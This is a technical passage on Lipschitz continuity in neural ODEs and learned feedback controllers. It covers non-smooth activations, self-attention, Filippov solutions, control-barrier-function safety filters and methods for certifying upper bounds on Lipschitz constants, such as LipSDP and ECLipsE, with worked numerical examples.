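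Solvers lose accuracy at a kink too. For example, the solution of x' = 1 + relu(x) with x(0) = −0.5 crosses the kink at x = 0 when t = 0.5 and reaches 0.6487 at t = 1. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method has an error at t = 1 of 0.0027 with steps of 0.2 and 0.00011 with steps of 0.04. Making the steps five times smaller should reduce a fourth-order error 625-fold, but here the error falls only 25-fold, as in a second-order method. Nearly all the error comes from the one step that crosses the kink.

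Verifiers that enclose a solution in a Taylor polynomial have a related problem, because they bound the remainder with a higher derivative of f, and ReLU isn't differentiable at zero. They have to split the set of states at the kink or replace ReLU with smooth upper and lower bounds.

### Components that are Lipschitz only on bounded regions

Squared ReLU has slope 2x for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is 2R for inputs up to R and infinite over all inputs. An ODE that uses it can also have a solution that goes to infinity in finite time. Products, which limited the Lipschitz bounds for many plant models to bounded regions, also appear in training and in gated networks, which multiply one signal by another. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a differential equation for the weights. The paper's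 neural ODE has exactly one solution, but the training equation is not globally Lipschitz and its solution can diverge in finite time. Clipping the gradients restores a unique solution for all training times.

Self-attention, the central component of transformers, is the most important case. It takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of linear transforms of them all. The weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens. Softmax and linear maps are Lipschitz, but a dot product multiplies inputs together, so it is not Lipschitz over all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any of the usual norms. The proof uses a token at zero, which gives equal weight to every token however far apart they are.

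An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, c and −c, shows why. The score of a pair is the product of its two tokens. The output for the token at zero is the average of the three, which is 0. If that token moves, its weights shift towards c or −c, and the slope of its output at zero is 1/3 + 2c²/3. This equals 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10. The term 2c²/3 is the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

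Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. Luo and colleagues quote two upper bounds from 2024 for n tokens in a ball of large radius δ, one growing as n²δ² and the other as √n δ². *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) refines the estimate by using the derivative of softmax at the actual attention weights. That derivative vanishes when all of a token's attention weight is on one other token, so the bound shrinks where attention is concentrated. An auditor who uses this estimate has to bound the derivative over the whole region, because concentrated attention at sampled states doesn't prove that attention is concentrated elsewhere.

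Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by √(variance + ε). The layer is Lipschitz only if the small constant ε is positive. With ε = 0 and two coordinates, the output is (1, −1) if x₁ > x₂ and (−1, 1) if x₁ < x₂, so the layer jumps where they are equal. With a positive ε, its Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, times any learned scale. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common default, 1/√ε is about 316.

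Normalising the inputs to attention can make a layer meet the Lipschitz condition. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) considers layers that do this. Normalisation limits the size of the inputs that attention receives, so the whole layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs, with no explicit dependence on the number of tokens. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) likewise obtains a constant for normalisation that depends on ε but not on the length of the input. The layer's bound multiplies the constant of attention by that of normalisation, so it also depends on ε, and the record of the equation should include the value of ε.

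### Continuous components with infinite slope

Putman's *Existence and uniqueness for integral curves* gives the standard example of a function that fails the Lipschitz condition, a rescaled version of the earlier counterexample to uniqueness. For t ≥ 0, the equation x' = √|x| with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x = 0 and x = t²/4. It also has infinitely many others, since x can stay at zero until any time c > 0 and then follow (t − c)²/4. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no finite L works on any region that contains zero.

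A simulation does not reveal this. A solver started at exactly zero returns zero at every step, but the true solution from 10⁻¹⁶ is (10⁻⁸ + t/2)², which reaches 25 at t = 10. A rounding error in the starting value therefore determines which of these results the simulation produces.

Some functions that contain a square root are still Lipschitz. The length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), is Lipschitz with constant 1. Even when a square root breaks the condition, as √x does at zero, a negative sign in front of it can keep the future unique. For example, the water level x in a tank that drains through a hole falls at a rate proportional to √x, so trajectories merge at zero instead of splitting there. The past is not unique, because a tank that is empty now could have emptied at any earlier time.

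### Jumps and Filippov solutions

A controller's output jumps when the controller takes the sign of a quantity, picks the option with the highest score (argmax), switches between sub-networks through a hard gate, or rounds its output to fixed levels. Rounding the weights does not introduce jumps, because it replaces one Lipschitz function with another.

A solution of x' = sign(x) starting from x = 0 can follow either x = t or x = −t. Both curves satisfy the equation at every time except the first instant. Under the convention sign(0) = 0, the state can also stay at zero. The earlier controller reverses the direction, with output −1 when x ≥ 0 and +1 when x < 0, and on the plant x' = u it leaves no ordinary solution starting from zero. The state cannot stay at zero, because its velocity there is −1, and it cannot move below zero, because the velocity there is +1.

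The mathematician Aleksei Filippov dealt with this by replacing f(x), at each state x, with the set F(x) of all averages of the values that f takes arbitrarily near x, ignoring values on sets of zero volume. A Filippov solution is a curve that equals the integral of its velocity, where the velocity lies in F(x) at almost every time. For the reversed equation, F(0) is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains 0, so staying at zero is now a solution.

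Such motion along a surface of discontinuity is called sliding. Suppose the velocity is (1, −1) above the line x₂ = 0 and (3, 1) below it. Both velocities push the state onto the line, and only their equal-weight average keeps it there, so the state slides along the line with velocity (2, 0). Neither branch of the controller produces that velocity. Real hardware approximates it by switching rapidly between the branches, which is why the sampled −1/+1 controller bounces around zero instead of resting there.

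Sliding suggests a check for an argmax or gated controller whose separate branches are smooth. The auditor compares the velocities on the two sides of each switching surface:

- If both point across it in the same direction, the trajectory crosses and stays unique.
- If both point towards it, the trajectory slides, and its future is still unique.
- If both point away from it, the trajectory can leave on either side, as with x' = sign(x).

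States where a velocity is tangent to the surface need separate treatment.

Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, state what is available in general. A Filippov solution exists for some time if f is measurable, a condition that any programmable function meets, and bounded near each state. The speed limit M still gives an existence time of b/M. Uniqueness forward in time follows from a one-sided condition,

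(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ μ|x − y|² for almost all x and y.

By the same Grönwall argument as before, the distance between two solutions then grows by at most a factor of e^(μt). The function −sign(x) satisfies the condition with μ = 0, although it has no Lipschitz constant. The function sign(x) fails it for every μ, because two states on opposite sides of zero move apart at speed 2 however close they are.

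When solutions are not unique, a certificate can still cover all of them. If every velocity in F(x) points into the safe set at each point x of its smooth boundary, no Filippov solution can leave the set. The certificate must explicitly cover all solutions, because a simulation shows only one.

An auditor can treat rounded outputs more simply, as a bounded disturbance. In the pendulum example with a controller of constant 1, the closed loop has L ≤ 10, and a torque error is multiplied by 8 in the velocity equation. Rounding the torque to multiples of 0.01 causes an error of at most 0.005, so the vector field changes by at most ε = 0.04. The earlier bound (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) keeps every rounded trajectory within 0.007 of the unrounded one at t = 0.1, but by t = 0.5 the bound is 0.59, which is useless for most purposes. The bound grows faster when L is larger, so an auditor can ignore rounding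 for less time.

Another option is to smooth the jump by replacing sign(x) with tanh(kx). The theorem then applies, with L = k. For k = 100, Grönwall's inequality allows a gap to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in 0.1 time units. The equation x' = tanh(100x) comes close to this bound: two starts 10⁻⁶ apart, one on each side of zero, are 0.019 apart after that time, a growth factor of 19,000. Each trajectory is now unique, but a sensor accurate to 10⁻⁶ can barely determine which one the system is on. The equation x' = −tanh(100x) has the same L, but its trajectories converge, so the one-sided constant gives a far better bound.

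### Safety filters

Engineers often place a safety filter between a learned controller and the plant. The filter passes the network's command through unless it is unsafe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. A common design uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive exactly at the safe states. For a plant x' = F(x) + G(x)u, the filter picks the input u closest to the network's command k(x) that satisfies

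∇h(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets the system approach the edge of the safe set only ever more slowly. Choosing u is a quadratic program (QP), meaning the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints.

With a single constraint, written b · u ≥ c, the answer has a closed form:

u = k + relu(c − b · k) b/|b|².

The filter is thus a ReLU correction. It is locally Lipschitz if k, b and c are locally Lipschitz and b is never zero. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) established local Lipschitz continuity for a QP with one barrier constraint.

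The Lipschitz condition is harder to check when there are several constraints, and whether it holds depends on how they intersect. The next table summarizes the results that Mestres and colleagues collected for smooth data, a strongly convex objective and a locally Lipschitz plant. A constraint is active if the chosen input satisfies it with equality. Slater's condition holds if some input satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

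| Condition at each state | Filter | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz | One solution |
| One direction relaxes all active constraints, and the rank of every subset of their gradients stays constant nearby | Locally Lipschitz | One solution |
| Slater's condition, one input, linear constraints | Locally Lipschitz | One solution |
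| Slater's condition, several inputs | Continuous, perhaps not Lipschitz | At least one solution, perhaps several |
| A bounded set contains an allowed input for all nearby states | Perhaps discontinuous | A Filippov solution |
| An allowed input exists, nothing more | Perhaps unbounded | No guarantee |

*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives a small example of a QP whose solution is continuous but not Lipschitz in the state x. The QP minimises |u|² subject to u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂. Slater's condition holds because u = (2 + |x₂|, 0) strictly satisfies both constraints. When x₂ lies between 0 and x₁²/2, the solution is (1, x₂/x₁). Moving from the state (s, 0) to (s, s²/2) therefore changes u₂ by s/2 over a distance of s²/2. This is a slope of 1/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks to 0. The gradients of the constraints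 in u, (1, 0) and (1, x₁), are linearly independent except at x₁ = 0, where they coincide.

Mestres and colleagues use an older four-input example by Stephen Robinson, in which one input has the same form x₂/x₁. They use that input as u in the system x₁' = 1/2, x₂' = u. Starting from the origin, (t/2, ct²) is a solution for every c from 0 to 1/8. Every function in this QP is smooth, so an auditor who checks only that these functions are smooth will miss that the solution isn't unique.

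Without Slater's condition, the filter may jump. In another of their examples, minimising u²/2 − 2u subject to xu ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) explains what such failures imply for the filter that picks the smallest safe input. If that input grows without limit near some state, there is no bounded safe controller and no continuous one. If it only jumps, a continuous safe controller may still exist and is worth looking for.

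The safety guarantee can depend on uniqueness. Let the safe states be x ≤ 0, with h(x) = −x, and let the closed loop be x' = √|x|. At every safe state h' = −√h, which meets the barrier condition with α(h) = √h. But the solution x(t) = t²/4 starts at x = 0 and immediately leaves the safe set. The usual theorem rules this out by assuming a Lipschitz controller, so a barrier certificate that omits the Lipschitz check is incomplete. For example, *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) assumes the condition in the table's second row at every state, and an auditor who applies its method has to prove that condition for the system at hand.

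Designers can also change the filter so that the condition holds by construction. The method of Agrawal and colleagues needs a Lipschitz controller that is known to satisfy the constraints. It finds the largest ball that is centered on this controller's output and fits inside the constraints, then picks the point in the ball nearest to the desired command. The result is Lipschitz with constant at most L_d + 2L_f + L_r, where L_d, L_f and L_r are the Lipschitz constants of the desired command, the known controller and the ball's radius. The method is conservative, because the ball may be much smaller than the set of safe inputs.

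Another approach replaces hard constraints with penalties. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves that such a soft filter is Lipschitz wherever its data are bounded and Lipschitz, without any independence condition. This makes it easier to guarantee a unique trajectory. But penalties permit constraint violations, which *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns may compromise safety, so the guarantee about where the trajectory goes is weaker.

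The auditor needs a numerical Lipschitz constant for a certificate, and knowing that a controller is locally Lipschitz is not enough to get one. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions according to which constraints are active and gives a formula for the filter in each. For linear plants with affine constraints, it also derives a global Lipschitz constant, which the auditor can use directly as L_p in the closed-loop bound.

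For some filters, solutions have been proved to exist but not to be unique. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) proves that a solution exists from every state with a positive safety margin, and that every solution, extended as far as possible, lasts for all time. An auditor can use such a result to support a claim about all solutions, but can't speak of "the" trajectory, because there may be more than one.

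### Dependence on time

Jumps in time do far less damage than jumps in the state. A theorem of Constantin Carathéodory covers vector fields that are continuous in x but only measurable in t. It gives exactly one solution, satisfying the equation at almost every time, if the speed at one fixed state has a finite integral over time and

|f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ L(t)|x − y|, with ∫₀ᵀ L(t) dt finite.

The Lipschitz constant may vary with time and even become infinite at isolated moments. The factor e^(LT) in Grönwall's inequality then becomes the exponential of the integral of L(t).

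Marion and colleagues assume that a neural ODE's weights are Lipschitz in depth, which corresponds to time, but solutions are therefore still unique if the weights jump from one layer to the next. Sampled control inputs can jump too. The backward equation of a ReLU network has a unique solution whenever no hidden unit's pre-activation stays at zero for any length of time, because the equation's coefficients are bounded and jump only in time.

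L(t) can go to infinity if it grows slowly enough that its integral stays finite. With L(t) = 1/(2√(1 − t)), the integral from 0 to 1 is 1, so gaps between solutions grow by at most a factor of e up to t = 1. With L(t) = 1/(1 − t), the integral from 0 to 1 − δ is ln(1/δ), which grows without bound as δ shrinks to 0.

The second kind of growth occurs in generative models. A flow-matching model learns a velocity v(t, x) that carries random noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. In the standard version, each noise sample z travels to a data point a along the straight line (1 − t)z + ta, and the network learns the average velocity at each point x and time t. If the data consist of a single point a, this average is (a − x)/(1 − t), so L(t) = 1/(1 − t). Every trajectory reaches a at t = 1. Trajectories of a Lipschitz equation never merge in finite time, so no finite bound on L(t) can hold up to t = 1.

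Two data points at −1 and 1, with one-dimensional Gaussian noise, give a harsher case. The ideal velocity is

v(t, x) = (tanh(tx/(1 − t)²) − x)/(1 − t).

The velocity field that carries the bell curve to the points 1 and −1 has a slope of 890 at x = 0 by t = 0.9. The integral of L(t) up to that time is about 39, so Grönwall's inequality allows the gap between two solutions to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷. A solution that starts just above zero ends at 1, and one that starts just below ends at −1. No continuous map can carry a bell curve onto two points, so the singularity at t = 1 comes from the task, and better training cannot remove it. The differential-equation form of a diffusion model has the same structure, with the noise level σ in place of 1 − t.

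The Lipschitz bound an auditor can certify depends on how the code computes the velocity. If a network outputs v directly from t and x and consists of Lipschitz parts, its Lipschitz constant is finite up to t = 1, so it can only approximate the ideal velocity near the end. Many models instead estimate the clean data point, and the code then subtracts x and divides by 1 − t. If the estimate has Lipschitz constant L_D, then L(t) is at most (L_D + 1)/(1 − t). Stopping at t = 0.99 limits the growth factor to 100^(L_D + 1), which is 10,000 for L_D = 1. Because this limit depends on the stopping time, the certificate should specify that time along with the weights.

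## Computing a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires only that L be finite, which can be shown by checking the components. Most of what an auditor wants to know beyond existence and uniqueness depends on how large L is. By Grönwall's inequality, the gap between two solutions grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt), so an error of 0.001 could reach 0.1 after a time of ln(100)/L, or about 4.6/L. For the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), this time is 1.3 with the bound L ≤ 3.5, and would be 0.13 with a bound ten times larger. The earlier bounds on solver error and model error contain the same exponential. L also limits how fast the state can change, because |f| is at most |f(x₀)| + Lb within distance b of x₀.

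### Lower bounds from sampling

The norm of the Jacobian at any single state, such as the 2.5 found earlier at the origin of the test case, is a lower bound on L. A developer can raise this bound by sampling many states and keeping the largest norm, or by gradient ascent on the norm. Neither method rules out a larger norm at a state the search missed.

Such places can be very small. The slope of tanh(100x) exceeds 1 only within 0.03 of zero, so a random state between −1 and 1 misses the steep part 97% of the time. If a vector field is steep only where ten coordinates all lie in bands this narrow, the steep part fills about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the box, and no feasible number of random samples will find it. Gradient search can also miss the maximum. In the test case, the slopes of tanh peak at the origin, so the gradient of the norm is zero there. A search that starts at the origin stays at 2.5, although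 the true constant is about 2.89.

Some published "lower bounds" are also not guaranteed to hold for every network. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) compares its results with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This is a lower bound if some input gives every activation a slope of 1, because it is then the norm of the Jacobian at that input, but some networks have no such input.

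Lower bounds are still worth computing, because if one exceeds a claimed upper bound, the claim is wrong. Luo and colleagues used gradient search this way to check their activation constants.

### How hard the exact value is

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard. Their result covers networks of the form M₂ relu(M₁x), which have one hidden ReLU layer. Given the matrices M₁ and M₂ and a number ℓ, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in the Euclidean norm, is at most ℓ. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the size of the matrices. The result doesn't rule out computing L exactly for a particular network, especially a small one.

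*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness result to the other p-norms. For networks with two hidden layers, approximating L to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Any fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must therefore be extremely loose on some networks.

The same paper shows that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, under a standard conjecture about how long logic problems take to solve. Systems with few states are therefore easier. For a two-state system, a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units divides the plane into at most 2,081 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an auditor can compute the norm of the Jacobian on every piece.

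### Products of layer norms

The certified bound that takes the least computation is the product of the weight matrices' norms and any activation Lipschitz constants above 1. It holds for all inputs and in any norm, as long as every layer uses the same norm. Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends this bound to any computation that a program can differentiate. It multiplies the constants along each path from input to output, then adds the products. For the test case, it gives the same bound as before, 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

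An auditor has to check how the software computes the spectral norm of a matrix M. The usual power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, and its estimate approaches the norm from below. A certificate therefore needs either a proven error margin added to that estimate or a formula that never underestimates the norm. One such formula takes the absolute values of the entries, multiplies the largest row sum by the largest column sum, and takes the square root of the product.

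The product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum. This would require each layer's most stretched output direction to line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux estimate that, for wide layers that each stretch one random direction far more than any other, every activation layer inflates the product by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so the total factor is roughly 100. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a more extreme example, in which y = relu(1000x) and z = relu(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0.

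Part of the looseness comes from the way the weights happen to be scaled. Dividing the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can greatly increase the product. An auditor can exploit the same freedom to reduce it. The Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer is W₁DW₀, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. For any diagonal matrix S with positive entries,

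W₁DW₀ = (W₁S) D (S⁻¹W₀),

because diagonal matrices commute. If the slopes are at most 1 in size, L is at most ‖W₁S‖ ‖S⁻¹W₀‖ for every choice of S, and an optimiser can look for the best one. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 that classifies handwritten digits. The plain product was 26.78. Rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a more elaborate method described below, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes.

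SeqLip, also from Scaman and Virmaux, tightens the product by taking consecutive pairs of weight matrices and maximising over the activation slopes between them. They compute this maximum exactly for small layers and use a greedy search for larger ones. The greedy search had an error of at most 1% in the tests where they could compute the exact answer, but it may stop below the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a certified upper bound.

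### Bounding the Jacobian over a region

For smooth activations and for ReLU alike, an auditor can bound L through the slopes that the activations can take. The Jacobian of the test case is

[[−2, 1.5d₂], [−1.5d₁, −2]],

where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of tanh at x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. The norm is a convex function of the slopes, so over this square of possible slopes it is largest at a corner. It equals 2 when both slopes are 0, 2.5 when both are 1, and (1.5 + √18.25)/2 ≈ 2.886 when one is 1 and the other 0. So L ≤ 2.89. The state (0, x₂) comes as close as we like to that corner as x₂ grows, so 2.886 is the true global constant. It raises the time in which an error can grow a hundredfold from 1.3 to 1.6.

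If ReLU replaces tanh, the slopes still lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound is the same. Every state with x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0 has slopes of exactly 1 and 0, so the global constant is again 2.886.

The slopes may have a narrower range on a bounded region. In the box where both coordinates are at most 0.5 in size, the slopes of tanh lie between 0.786 and 1, so the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian have sizes between 1.18 and 1.5. We can write the Jacobian as the midpoint matrix [[−2, 1.34], [−1.34, −2]], whose norm is 2.41, plus an error matrix with a zero diagonal and off-diagonal entries of size at most 0.16, whose norm is therefore at most 0.16. Adding the two norms gives a certified bound of 2.57. This bound is nearly tight, since the Jacobian at (0, 0.5) has norm 2.567.

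A common shortcut for the last step replaces each entry by its largest absolute value. Here that gives [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 2]], which has norm 3.5, so the shortcut loses all the improvement from restricting the region. For the ReLU version, restricting to the box doesn't improve the bound either, because all four combinations of slopes occur arbitrarily close to the origin. In a box that touches neither axis, the ReLU field is linear and one Jacobian gives the exact constant.

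For a deep network, the bound is computed layer by layer. The region limits the input of each neuron, which limits the neuron's slope, and the slope limits are used to bound the Jacobian. RecurJac (2019) stores these bounds as intervals. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) instead uses linear functions of earlier quantities, which preserves some cancellations that intervals lose, and shows that RecurJac is a looser special case. The method handles ReLU by bounding the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink includes all averages of the nearby Jacobians. If the result is too loose, the method splits the problem into smaller parts.

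Its bound is for the infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest coordinate in absolute value. Converting to the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by up to √n for n states. An auditor can avoid the conversion by using the infinity norm for the whole certificate, since the Picard–Lindelöf theorem holds in any norm. The test case's global constant in that norm is 3.5, the largest possible row sum.

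For smooth networks, samples of the Jacobian can also give a certified bound. If the Jacobian changes by at most K per unit of distance, its norm at any state is at most its norm at a nearby sample plus K times the distance between them. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses curvature bounds like K to bound the outputs of smooth networks, and cites several methods for computing them. In the test case, K is about 1.16, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. If we divide the box into a 50 by 50 grid and evaluate the Jacobian at the centre of each cell, every state is within 0.01 of a sample, and the bound is 2.58. With twelve state variables, the same spacing would take about 2 × 10²⁰ samples. ReLU networks have no finite K, except on regions where no unit switches on or off.

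### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues found a way to use the activations' slope limits without enumerating any slopes. Consider two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δzᵢ be the resulting change in the input of neuron i, and Δaᵢ the change in its output. LipSDP assumes that the slope of the activation between any two points lies in a known interval. For ReLU and tanh this interval runs from 0 to 1, so Δaᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ, which means that

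Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP then looks for a number ρ and non-negative weights λᵢ, the multipliers, such that

ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² − 2 Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δa, including combinations that the network never produces. For the combinations it does produce, the sum is non-negative. Then |Δf|² ≤ ρ|Δx|², and √ρ is a certified bound on L.

In a network with one hidden layer, Δz = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δa. Collecting the terms turns the condition into a requirement that the matrix

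[[ρI, −W₀ᵀΛ], [−ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁]]

has no negative eigenvalue, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The block ρI is the allowance for the squared change in the output, and W₁ᵀW₁ is that squared change. The blocks that contain Λ come from the slope condition. Since ρ and the multipliers enter linearly, finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of optimisation problem for which solvers find the global optimum. A deeper network adds one set of multipliers per hidden layer.

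A small example shows the gain over norm products. Take f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x). The product of norms is √5 × √2 = 3.16, and the best rescaling reduces it to 3. With ρ = 4 and multipliers 1 and 2, the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition equals

(2Δx − Δa₁ − Δa₂)² + 2Δa₂²,

which is never negative. Hence L ≤ 2, and anyone can check this by multiplying out the squares. The improvement comes from the signs. Both tanh terms rise with x, so their changes partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

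But the true constant is 1. The LipSDP condition does not include the network's biases, so its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. The function tanh(2x) − tanh(x + 10) has the same weights, and its constant is almost exactly 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that ignoring the biases can make the bound for a ReLU or tanh layer too large by a factor proportional to the layer's width, and that these errors can multiply from layer to layer.

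For the test case, the auditor should put the whole vector field into the condition, with Δf = −2Δx + WΔa. Setting both multipliers to 4.33 then gives ρ = 8.33 and L ≤ 2.89, which is the true global constant. If the auditor bounds only the network and then adds 2 for the linear term, the bound is 3.5 again. Bounding a controller separately loses precision in the same way. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) study discrete-time loops in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* and point out that replacing a controller with one global gain discards the coupling between plant and network. Their method keeps part of this coupling, using matrices whose size does not depend on the network's depth.

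One of LipSDP's three versions is wrong. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but looser. LipSDP-Network added conditions on pairs of neurons and seemed the most accurate. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a bound. LipSDP-Network wrongly assumes that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, its output does too. If one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input rises more, but only the second output changes. The original paper is still the standard reference for the method, so an auditor should ask which version produced a given bound.

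Computation time rises quickly with width. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds to bound a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. They also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in 12 minutes, by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. The resulting bound is valid but has some of the looseness of norm products. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but one that scales much worse than norm products.

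### Working through the layers in sequence

In the LipSDP matrix for a deep network, nonzero blocks lie only on the diagonal and directly beside it, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. ECLipsE, published in 2024, uses this pattern to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent chain of small ones. It chooses the multipliers for the first hidden layer and condenses that layer into a small "messenger" matrix, which it uses to choose the next layer's multipliers, and so on to the output. Because the algorithm fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, they may not give the tightest possible bound, but any multipliers that satisfy the conditions give a valid one. The computation time grows in proportion to depth.

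*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) also uses information about the region, a ball of inputs. At each layer, the messenger matrix yields a Lipschitz bound for the input of every neuron. Multiplying that bound by the ball's radius bounds how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. This gives a narrower range of activation slopes to use in the next condition. Of the three variants, Acc gives each neuron its own multiplier, Fast uses one per layer, and CF replaces the optimisation with a formula and runs almost instantly.

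The largest experiments used random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, five inputs and a ball of radius 1, with a time limit of one hour. Ordinary LipSDP exceeded the limit, so Xu and Sivaranjani split the networks into ten-layer pieces and ran LipSDP on them with three parallel workers. Acc took a similar time with one worker. Its bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP's for 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than 10⁹ times smaller for 60 layers of 120 neurons. These ratios overstate the difference between the two algorithms, because Acc's bound is local, while LipSDP's is global and was also loosened by the splitting.

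A second experiment computed local bounds on smaller and smaller balls around a fixed point, for a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre had norm 0.0015. The Acc bound dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and the Fast bound at 1/125, and both came close to 0.0015 for smaller balls. We would expect this because the network used leaky ReLU, and in a small enough ball the inputs to most neurons don't change sign. Local bounds seem to improve less on the product of norms for trained networks. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, they certified resistance to disturbances 6 times larger, on average, than the product of norms did.

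The method's theorems require slope limits that hold over a neuron's whole input range. The paper's printed formula for tanh takes the highest slope from the end of the range nearer to zero. This is wrong if the range contains zero, where the slope is 1. In the test case's box around the origin, the formula would set both slope limits to 0.786 and give a bound of 2.33, below the norm of 2.5 at the origin. An auditor should therefore check the limits that the code uses. The guarantee that each small problem has a solution also assumes that a neuron's slope limits do not have opposite signs. Swish and GELU can break this assumption because their slopes are slightly negative for some inputs.

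### Exact methods

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the on/off patterns that occur in the region. The ReLU version of the test case has four patterns, one for each quadrant of the plane, with norms of 2, 2.5, 2.886 and 2.886. The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units, so exact methods are designed to avoid checking them all.

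*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) represents each unit's state as a binary variable and passes the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver. The main formulation covers single-output networks in the 1-norm and the infinity norm. A vector field has one output per state variable, so an auditor has to combine the constants of its components. In the infinity norm the result is exact, because the field's constant is the largest of the component constants. In the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared component constants is a valid bound but may be loose. In the test case each component has constant 2.5, and combining them this way gives 3.54, which is worse than the simplest bound.

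*ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound to bound the Lipschitz constant of networks built from piecewise linear functions, over a region or the whole space. It divides the problem by fixing the states of more and more units, computes an upper bound for each part, and discards parts whose upper bound is below a value already achieved elsewhere. If the auditor stops it early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them is the most that further computation could tighten the upper bound. Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, and neither applies to tanh networks.

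### When a local bound applies

The bound of 2.57 for the test case holds only inside the box. To use it in Grönwall's inequality, the auditor needs both trajectories to stay in the box throughout. The region should also be convex, as for any bound derived from the Jacobian. The trajectory from (1, 0) starts outside the box, so the local bound does not apply to its first part.

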